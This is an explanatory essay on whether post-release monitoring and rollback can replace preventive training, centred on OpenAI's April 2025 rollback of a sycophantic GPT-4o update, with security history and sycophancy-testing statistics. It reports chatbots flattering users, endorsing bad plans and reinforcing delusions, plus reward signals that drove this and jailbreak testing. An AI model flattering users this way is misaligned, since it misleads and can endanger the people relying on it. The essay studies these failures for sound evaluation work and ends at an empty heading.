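# Can monitoring and rollback after release replace training that prevents AI failures?

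## What would it mean for monitoring and rollback to replace preventive training?

AI developers can change a model's training to prevent bad behaviour, or they can release the model, watch how it behaves in use, and withdraw or repair it when something goes wrong. OpenAI did the latter in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people. This approach is attractive because training is slow and expensive, nobody can fully predict what behaviour it will produce, and an earlier version of the model is usually still available. Whether good enough monitoring would make prevention unnecessary depends partly on what "replace" means and partly on how these systems work.

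### How developers make an assistant

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces from its input. A training program, not a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's output by some measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, lists six stages in making an AI system: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, release, and then monitoring and updates. In practice the stages overlap.

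Pretraining takes the most computing power. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a base model, has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet an assistant, so if it is given someone's business plan, it might continue writing the plan.

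Post-training turns the base model into a model that answers prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. Engineers first train the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the developer has to decide how much each one counts.

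Suppose someone wants to put their savings into a frozen-yoghurt shop on a street where three such shops have already closed, and asks a chatbot for its opinion. The chatbot could ask what happened to the other three, or it could call the plan bold. If users click thumbs-up more often after praise, and the developer gives those clicks too much weight, training will make the chatbot more likely to praise this plan, and quite possibly essays and diets too. Researchers call this failure sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

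When training ends, the developer freezes the model's weights, and ordinary conversations do not change them. But few people use the model by itself. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters, web access and other software. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, explains in *AI governance challenges part 2* that the developer usually adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before every request and hidden from the user. Filters, often small AI models themselves, block some requests and answers. Tools let the model run code or use websites, and a model that takes many such steps to pursue a goal is called an agent.

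A developer can change all of these surrounding parts without altering the weights, so they are the natural place for a quick fix. But they control the model less reliably than they appear to. The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one continuous piece of text, so a user can sometimes write a message that overrides the developer's instructions.

### Where a developer can step in

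Before release, the developer of the yoghurt chatbot can try preventive training, which means choosing data, rewards or training methods so that the flattery does not arise or disappears before anyone outside sees it. The developer might give thumbs-up clicks less weight, or add examples of tactful criticism. This need not involve repeating pretraining, since it can be done in post-training, which uses much less computing power but a lot of human labour.

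The developer can also run a regression test by giving every new version the same 200 weak business plans and checking whether the share that gets praise has gone up. The developer uses the result only to decide whether to go ahead, and the test itself does not change the model.

The developer can start with a staged release, giving the new version to a few users first and widening access if no problem appears. Software or human reviewers then monitor real use by checking conversations, complaints and usage figures for failures, either as they happen or afterwards. If they find repeated failures, the developer can roll back, replacing the new model or its settings with an earlier version. This works only where the developer runs the model on computers it controls, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public for download.

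The developer can also keep the new model and patch it. A patch is a targeted change to the finished model, or to the system around it, that leaves the training that caused the fault unchanged. One example is adding a line to the system prompt, such as "point out serious risks in business plans". Another is briefly training the finished model further while keeping the reward that caused the flattery in the training process for the next model. Developers routinely update released models with further training, so the boundary between patching and preventive training is blurry. The distinction depends on whether the cause of the fault carries over to the next model.

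### Three things that "substitute" can mean

People who say that monitoring and rollback can substitute for preventive training may have quite different claims in mind.

- Full replacement: the developer leaves training as it is, and monitoring and rollback alone keep the harm acceptable.
- Stopgap: monitoring and rollback hold the harm down until the developer has retrained the model.
- Extra layer: the developer does preventive training anyway, and monitoring catches some of what it misses.

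Full replacement is the claim under test; hardly anyone disputes the other two. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) built a patch explicitly as a stopgap, because major new versions are costly and infrequent and leave customers with known safety gaps in between. Their patch is a small learned prefix placed before the model's input, and it adds only 0.003% to LLaMA-2's parameter count. It steers the model towards the behaviour of a safer reference model, so even this very light repair depends on someone having a safer model to copy.

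*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) argues for layers of safeguards in training, in the product and after release. Each layer has gaps, but a failure that gets through one may be stopped by the next. Training is the first of these layers, so the argument doesn't support removing it. The argument also depends on the layers having different gaps. If a developer trains on thumbs-up clicks and then monitors thumbs-up clicks, the two safeguards are more like one layer because they are likely to miss the same failures.

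Some invented numbers make the difference between the claims easier to see. Say the chatbot discusses 100,000 business plans a day and wrongly praises 2% of them, and the developer needs three days to notice and one more to roll back. The number of people who get bad advice is then

100,000 × 0.02 × 4 = 8,000.

If monitoring and rollback are an extra layer, preventive training lowers the 2% and monitoring shortens the four days. If they are a stopgap, the developer accepts the 8,000 once and then fixes the cause. Under full replacement, the faulty reward remains when the developer trains the next model, which will probably flatter people too. The developer then either accepts more flattery at each release or stays on the old model indefinitely. The calculation also assumes that monitoring detects the problem. If praise for a bad plan looks like a satisfied customer in the usage figures, the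 flattery could continue for a year instead of four days.

Monitoring and rollback can fully replace preventive training only if, for every release, monitoring finds the failure soon enough, the rollback or patch removes it, and the damage done in the meantime is tolerable. How much damage is tolerable is partly a value judgement and depends on the type of harm, since 8,000 people losing their savings is worse than 8,000 people being complimented on a bad poem.

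### The older dispute over "penetrate and patch"

Computer security went through a version of this argument fifty years ago. In the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once, and the US military wanted to handle secret and unclassified work on the same machines. It gave "tiger teams" permission to try to break into systems that were supposed to be secure. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the Air Force that no known tiger team had failed. Fixing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all, and if a team failed to break in, no one would know whether the system was secure. Anderson's panel concluded that a system not designed to be secure from the start had little chance of being made secure later. The historians MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, summarise the panel's view of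 patching as difficult, expensive and probably futile.

Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had commissioned that study, had also taken part in break-ins. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) described a "penetrate and patch treadmill". One intelligence organisation put substantial effort into fixing an operating system called GCOS, and the tiger team easily got round the fixes. The manufacturer Honeywell corrected every implementation flaw that the team had reported in another system, Multics, but the team broke in again through a hole that the corrections had opened. Schell thought this was to be expected, because flaws came from the difficulty of the design problem rather than from stupidity. The people writing the fixes were therefore likely to make mistakes too, and new attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could.

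One of Schell's cases is very close to this question. Some people had argued that a computer need not prevent every unauthorised access if it recorded each one. Multics kept a protected record and logged the tiger team's intrusions in it, but the team then edited the record to delete its traces.

Schell's alternative was the security kernel, a small set of programs and hardware that every request for information must pass through. Its designers would work from a mathematical model and could check the result against it. In 1994, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues described penetrate and patch as a task that was "in most cases, unending" in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*. Engineers could not repair some flaws because the system depended on those flaws to run.

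Marcus Ranum later made the case more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), which lists penetrate and patch third. Ranum, who had designed firewalls, wrote that patching only leaves a program "toughened by trial and error" and does not improve its design. He argued that if the method worked, Internet Explorer should have run out of bugs after ten years of fixing two or three a month.

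The best reply to this is a blog post by the security company Errata Security, *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008). It argues that bugs would run out only if companies stopped writing new code, which they will not do, and that "do it right the first time" is useless advice to programmers who do not yet know what right is. On this view, a good test teaches a general lesson. For example, if a tester guesses a password, the organisation should change its password policy as well as the password.

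That is a good defence of testing and patching but not of full replacement, since the lessons are supposed to change how people build the next system. Advocates of better design did not get everything they wanted either. Landwehr and colleagues concede that better design methods do not remove the need to test, and MacKenzie and Pottinger describe how the market undercut efforts to build the most rigorously secure systems.

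The parallel with AI is imperfect. Schell's designers faced an enemy who needed only one remaining hole, but nobody is searching for a business plan that the chatbot will overpraise. The harm from sycophancy depends roughly on how often it happens, so a monitor that catches the common cases addresses most of the harm. The older argument is stronger where somebody is deliberately trying to get round a model's safeguards.

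### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

In another respect the AI developer is worse off. One of the Multics flaws let a user change a request after the computer had approved it but before the computer carried it out. An engineer could find the code responsible and rewrite it. The chatbot's tendency to praise yoghurt shops comes from the same weights that produce its grammar and politeness, rather than from a specific line of code, and researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly. Developers therefore change behaviour indirectly, through data, rewards or instructions, and cannot directly see what else has changed.

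Training a model on one narrow task can substantially change its behavior on others. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

A harmless case shows the same kind of spread in commercial products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a check of its verbal tics found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, which did not seem alarming. The habit was worse some months later with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that it clustered in "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked,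 the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored answers that mentioned these creatures higher than answers that did not.

OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy setting, but as training went on, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the setting. OpenAI thinks the habit also reinforced itself, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as training examples, and those answers now mentioned goblins.

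Monitoring found the problem, but tracing the cause took months. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which also had the habit. OpenAI patched Codex, its coding tool, by adding an instruction that suppresses mentions of goblins. It also published a short command that lets users remove the instruction.

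## What did the rollback of ChatGPT's sycophantic update fix?

OpenAI could spend months on the goblins because they did no harm. It had much less time to deal with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The rollback took only a few days and removed the worst of the flattery. But the restored version was also sycophantic, and GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

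### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update improved "both intelligence and personality". OpenAI expected users to find the change subtle and told them little about it.

Users noticed the update's sycophancy at once. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Some of the other reported answers were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and whom ChatGPT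 praised for speaking their truth. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on the episode, reproduces a remark by the AI researcher Connor Leahy that the number of "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" arriving by email had risen at least tenfold. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the flattery may have had effects outside the chat window.

OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it patched the system prompt, which it says was a quick way to reduce much of the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults while it switched versions. The update was fully removed about four days after its full release.

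The Sunday patch makes it harder to say what was wrong with the update. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", as Georgetown Law notes. The patch may have removed a bad instruction, covered up a tendency that came from training, or done both. OpenAI still rolled the update back, which suggests that it did not think a new prompt was enough.

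### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes to post-training separately and then combine them in a single model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and memory, a feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

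The most likely cause of the sycophancy was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Say the main reward gives a frank answer about the yoghurt shop 8 points and a flattering answer 6, so frankness leads by 2. Users' thumbs would give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If engineers give the thumbs a fifth of the total weight, the scores become

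frank: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4
flattering: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6.

Frankness still leads by 0.8, so the new signal passes its test. Suppose another change, on its own, would reduce the original 2-point lead by 1 point, so it passes too. If the two effects add up, the lead becomes 2 − 1.2 − 1 = −0.2, and training starts to make flattery more likely. Real effects may not simply add up, but the example shows how changes that pass separate tests can still cause a failure when combined.

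The main reward signal was a form of preventive training, and it apparently worked until other changes weakened it. Monitoring then caught the resulting failure. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* concludes more generally that new signals can undo old fixes and that "problems don't stay solved". A developer that relies on prevention therefore has to keep checking that it still works, even when nobody has deliberately removed it.

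ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make it worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* makes the plausible but unconfirmed prediction that the link is stronger, because a model with a record of its user can choose compliments that are more likely to work.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the thumbs data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought that using thumbs-up data for training at all was risky. OpenAI's conclusion was narrower. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its teams found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which would still allow OpenAI to use the same data with less weight. In its first statement,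 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, but it did not promise to stop rewarding models for pleasing users.

### How the update got through the checks

OpenAI had several chances to stop the update. Its engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tried these on some users, and a version that staff called HH clearly did best.

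The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts rather than live users, covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. HH did well on them, including most of those on behaviour. None was a release test for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this work part of the release process. Methods for testing sycophancy already existed. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

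The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide or health. Sycophancy doesn't fit such tests well, because it harms the person asking the question. OpenAI also measured some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those results mainly to track overall progress. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing that spring. More time might not have helped, since the tests targeted other problems.

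The trial with a small share of users was probably the most misleading check. OpenAI compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people preferred, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But OpenAI had just trained HH partly on thumbs clicks, so the trial was hardly independent, and a larger one would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

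Trial users liked a version that OpenAI's most vocal users hated a few days later, and both reactions could be genuine. A click records how one answer feels at that moment, and one compliment is pleasant. The problem is easier to see after the tenth compliment, or when people compare screenshots and find that ChatGPT praises all of them just as lavishly. OpenAI's explanation was partly similar. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

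Only the remaining check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", found a problem. Experienced staff talk to the model before a launch and judge whether it behaves as it should, and some of them thought HH "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were worried about tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources say that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to continue conversations and to validate users, and three employees say the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific diagnosis before release.

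Managers put good figures from users ahead of the testers' unease and launched the update. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision, and Willison considers it the biggest mistake in the affair. The case is also weaker evidence that nobody can anticipate such failures before release, because the testers noticed this one without a dedicated test but did not have the authority to stop the launch.

### What OpenAI changed in its process

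OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, including deception, hallucination, reliability and personality, could block a launch even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would give some updates to volunteers first in an "alpha" phase, put more weight on hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

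*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* supports most of this but also proposes that if the expert testers collectively object, the launch should stop unless someone can persuade them that it should go ahead. It also objects that a sycophancy test addresses the failure OpenAI has just had, not failures for which no test exists yet. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, says that OpenAI definitely should have had a sycophancy test, but that it is not obvious what the test would have shown.

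Most of these changes move detection to before the release. Although its rollback was quick and fairly successful, OpenAI mainly concluded that it should have stopped the update earlier. It still saw a role for monitoring, writing that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone. This supports using monitoring in addition to preventive training, but gives little support to replacing that training entirely.

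### What the restored version was like

OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". OpenAI had first released this version, which staff called GG, in late March. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI knew this but restored GG because going back further would have lost its improvements in maths, science and coding.

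OpenAI's choice was commercially reasonable, but it shows how imprecise a rollback is. The company could only choose among whole versions, each with its own mix of good and bad qualities, so it could not combine the coding ability of the March version with the behavior of an earlier one. It isn't clear that an earlier version would have been free of sycophancy either. VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement* describes a test in which researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford found some sycophancy in every model they examined.

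There is little direct independent evidence of how sycophantic the restored version was. When a CNN reporter (2025) asked it whether she was a god, it answered that no evidence supported this in the literal sense. One user had said that the April update called them a divine messenger, so this answer was better, but it was only one question. Two weeks after the rollback, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything, though this was an opinionated article rather than a systematic comparison. In July, Georgetown Law wrote that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification. It also asked what testing OpenAI had done to confirm that the fixes worked.

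Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT continued to act as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York, for instance, that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

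These cases can't show how much harm the restored version caused. Reporters looked for people in crisis, and nobody knows how many of them would have become ill using a franker chatbot or no chatbot at all. Some of the trouble began before the April update. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. But the dates make it hard to blame everything on an update that was fully live for about four days.

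OpenAI's monitoring was poorly suited to finding this slower problem. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. It noticed the problem with the April update because the change was sudden and users complained loudly. Users had less reason to complain about a level of flattery they had been used to since March. GG also looked good compared with HH, so returning to GG could seem to have solved the problem.

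A milder fault that lasts for months can easily do more damage than a bad one that lasts for days. Suppose that GG wrongly praised 6% of business plans and HH 20%, and that people submitted 100,000 plans a day. Over four days, the extra flattery from HH would amount to

100,000 × 0.14 × 4 = 56,000

bad answers. If nothing else changed in the 100 days between the end of the rollback and the release of GPT-5, the restored version would give

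100,000 × 0.06 × 100 = 600,000.

The rates are invented, and HH's individual answers were probably worse than GG's. But a quick rollback limits only the first number. To reduce the second, OpenAI needed a model that flattered people less than GG did.

### What GPT-5 added

The rollback was a stopgap, and OpenAI never presented it as the whole remedy. In the statement announcing it, OpenAI said it was also refining its "core training techniques" and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher whom Georgetown Law cites, also thought a full solution would require substantial changes to how developers train models.

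OpenAI released GPT-5 to all users as the new default model on 7 August 2025, announcing it in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). OpenAI described it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. The company also offered several optional personalities and said that all of them met its internal standard for reducing sycophancy, according to Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025). This is limited evidence because OpenAI was judging its own product by its own standard, but some outside tests also suggest that GPT-5 is less sycophantic.

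Hill and Valentino-DeVries report two of these tests. In October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice specific to the condition instead of just recommending a crisis line. It still did not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated mental health crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

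Both tests were mainly about people in distress, so they are weaker evidence of whether GPT-5 would also be more honest about a frozen-yoghurt shop. GPT-5 was also a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of any one change in training. Even so, GPT-5 seems to have been better than the version that the rollback restored.

After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. OpenAI had lacked this kind of monitoring in the spring. But the figure measures users' condition, not the quality of ChatGPT's answers, and without a comparable figure for GPT-4o, it can't show whether GPT-5 made things better.

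Some users continued to complain of sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. One person using ChatGPT for a startup deliberately suggested weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Another wrote that ChatGPT 5 "agrees with everything" and was making their health anxiety worse. The complaints concern both GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers found these discussions by searching for 73 words associated with sycophancy, so the sample cannot show how common the problem was. Users' memories are also not very reliable. One recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and thought the flattery had started after May.

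Other users complained of too little warmth. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that some said GPT-5 had forgotten the rapport they had built up with GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes how OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after users objected. OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5 to use phrases such as "good question" more often. It said that its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. OpenAI had lacked such tests in April, but they were now part of its decision.

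The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily return visits were among the measures on which HH had done well in April.

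## Can regression tests catch a behaviour such as sycophancy before release?

The flattery tests OpenAI had by August 2025 would probably have caught HH in April, since it flattered people often and blatantly. Such tests are much less likely to catch faults that are rare, that emerge only late in a conversation, or that nobody has thought to look for.

### Building the test

Engineers who test ordinary software can usually expect the same input to give the same output. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that machine learning systems break this assumption. A chatbot may warn one person about the yoghurt shop and praise the plan to the next, even though the model hasn't changed. A regression test for sycophancy therefore has to compare how often two versions of the model flatter people.

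The developer first chooses the prompts. The 200 prompts with weak business plans should vary in trade, tone and degree of weakness, and resemble what users really ask. The developer should also add some good plans, because otherwise a chatbot that condemns every plan would get a perfect score.

The developer next needs a definition of the fault that two people could apply and mostly agree on. "Too flattering" is too vague, but "calls the plan promising without mentioning the three closed shops" is fairly easy to check. The developer can also change a prompt in a way that should not affect the answer, then see whether the answer changes. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) automates this for small programs that sort text into categories. For instance, a spam filter that catches "Win a free iPhone now" should also catch the same message about a smartphone. To test for sycophancy,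 the developer could present the same plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the chatbot calls the stranger's plan risky and the user's plan bold, it is flattering the user, and nobody has to decide how good the plan is.

People or another AI model then score the answers. Model graders are cheap enough to score tens of thousands of answers, but they may also favour flattering ones, so the developer needs to compare a sample of their scores with scores from people.

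Finally, the developer compares the new version with the current one. The tool Alteron stores the accepted version's answers to a fixed set of inputs, gives the new version the same inputs, and blocks the release if a serious behaviour has worsened by more than a preset amount. In one of its trials, a retrained model's accuracy rose from 46% to 73%, so the update would have passed a check of accuracy alone. But when Hossain and colleagues inserted extra spaces into the text, the share of cases in which the model behaved consistently fell from 69% to 45%.

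It helps to set the threshold for blocking a release before seeing the test results. HH had excellent figures from users, and figures like that make it easy for a manager to find reasons to discount a worrying score.

OpenAI already tests new models in this way for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, says that the company rechecks each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and also looks for new ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's tests and risks that OpenAI published with it, says that half the prompts in some of these tests come from an attacking program that OpenAI did not use to produce training data. A sycophancy test also needs material that was not used in training. If a developer trains a model on the 200 plans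 and then tests it on them, a good score may only mean that the model has learned to criticise those plans.

### One conversation, turn by turn

Many chatbots will criticise a bad plan at first and then give way when the user objects, so some test items need several turns. Suppose the user's first message describes the yoghurt shop, mentions the three closures and asks for an opinion. The chatbot warns that the street may not have enough customers. The user replies that their family is being negative too and they had hoped for some support. In the third message, they say they have dreamed of this for six years and know the street better than any computer. In the fourth, they ask the chatbot to confirm that the plan is good, because they sign the lease tomorrow.

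Nothing in those replies makes a fourth shop more likely to survive. The grader gives the last answer 0 if it still states the risk plainly, 1 if it mentions the risk only in passing, and 2 if it endorses the plan. The developer might count only a 2 as a failure. The answer can take a gentler tone and say that the decision belongs to the user.

The item also needs a control, in which the user's third message reveals that all three shops closed because their shared landlord went bankrupt. That is a real reason for more optimism, so the chatbot fails if it repeats its warning unchanged. Without the control, the developer might pick the most stubborn version of the chatbot, mistaking its stubbornness for honesty.

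A fixed script makes versions easy to compare, but its later messages may not fit the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot praised the plan in its first answer, for example, the scripted complaint about negativity makes no sense. Testers can instead have a second model play the user and respond to what the chatbot actually wrote. This is more realistic, but the conversations will vary, which makes versions harder to compare.

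The extra turns can change the result a lot. If a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving in each time the user pushes, a test with one push will find a failure rate of 2%. Over 20 pushes, the chance that it gives in at least once is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the new version gets through all 200 plans without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

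(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a chatbot has no failures in 200 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.5%. If people submit 100,000 plans a day, a chatbot could pass every trial and still give bad advice on well over a thousand of them daily. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

A regression test more often has to detect a rise from one rate, p₁, to another, p₂. The number of trials needed for each version is roughly

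n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 2,300 trials per version. If a rarer fault also doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, detecting the rise takes about 23,500 trials per version, ten times as many.

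HH was one of the easier cases to detect. With the invented rates from the last section, 6% for GG and 20% for HH, fewer than 90 plans per version would have been enough to show the difference.

In practice the numbers are less favourable than those the formulas give, partly because trials are rarely independent. A developer that asks about the yoghurt shop 30,000 times learns a lot about how the model answers questions about yoghurt shops, but not much about how it responds to essays or diets. Similarly, 20 answers from one conversation are much less informative than 20 from separate conversations.

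Grading errors also make rare failures harder to detect. Suppose a grader catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1% of good answers. A rise in the true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% then appears as a rise from about 1.1% to 1.2%, and detecting it takes about 180,000 trials per version instead of 23,500. When failures are rare, improving the grader may therefore help more than adding trials.

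False alarms also add up across tests. If a developer checks 20 behaviours and none has changed, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will seem significantly worse, assuming the tests are independent. The developer can repeat any failed test with new prompts before letting it block a release, which takes little extra work and is better than getting used to ignoring failures.

### What an outside audit found

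*LLM Spirals of Delusion* is an audit of ChatGPT by researchers mostly at Princeton. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, grandiose or psychotic ideas, and home-made science. Kimi K2, an openly available model, then played a user with a "seeker" personality for 20 turns. The researchers ran every opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the chat window and through the programming interface, which lets software send prompts to a model directly. This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 answers from ChatGPT. For the chat window, research assistants copied each message across by hand.

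Two assistants and a GPT-5 grader scored each answer for four bad behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In the chat window, GPT-4o showed three times as much severity-weighted bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. GPT-5 was only slightly better on the good behaviours, and it remained sycophantic and seldom pushed back.

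The choice of interface mattered almost as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface as in the chat window, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window, though the gap was smaller. Someone who tested both models only through the programming interface, as most researchers do, would therefore have overestimated how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o for ChatGPT's users. The versions tested through the programming interface were the ones that OpenAI's documentation presents as the way to evaluate the chat models.

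The chat product can include filters and a system prompt that the programming interface lacks, which may explain some of the gap. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the surrounding safeguards to find faults in the model itself. That is a good reason to test the bare model, but a developer also has to test the finished product to know what users will experience.

The researchers also tested the same model name twice through the programming interface, two months apart, and the behaviour completely reversed. A published sycophancy score can therefore go out of date without any visible new release. Zhou warns that companies building products on someone else's model face the same problem, because a product's behaviour can change without any change to the company's own code.

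The audit is better evidence of differences between versions than of how often real users encounter these problems. It had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, all deliberately provocative. The two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours), although the main results did not depend on which grader the researchers used. The audit covers models from 2024 and 2025.

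OpenAI reports some closely related tests for its newer models. The GPT-6 Astra card describes long conversations with simulated users about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Astra broke OpenAI's policies in these conversations less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Flattery has probably done the most harm in these areas, but a chatbot could do well on all three and still flatter users about other things, such as a business plan.

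### Replaying old conversations with a new model

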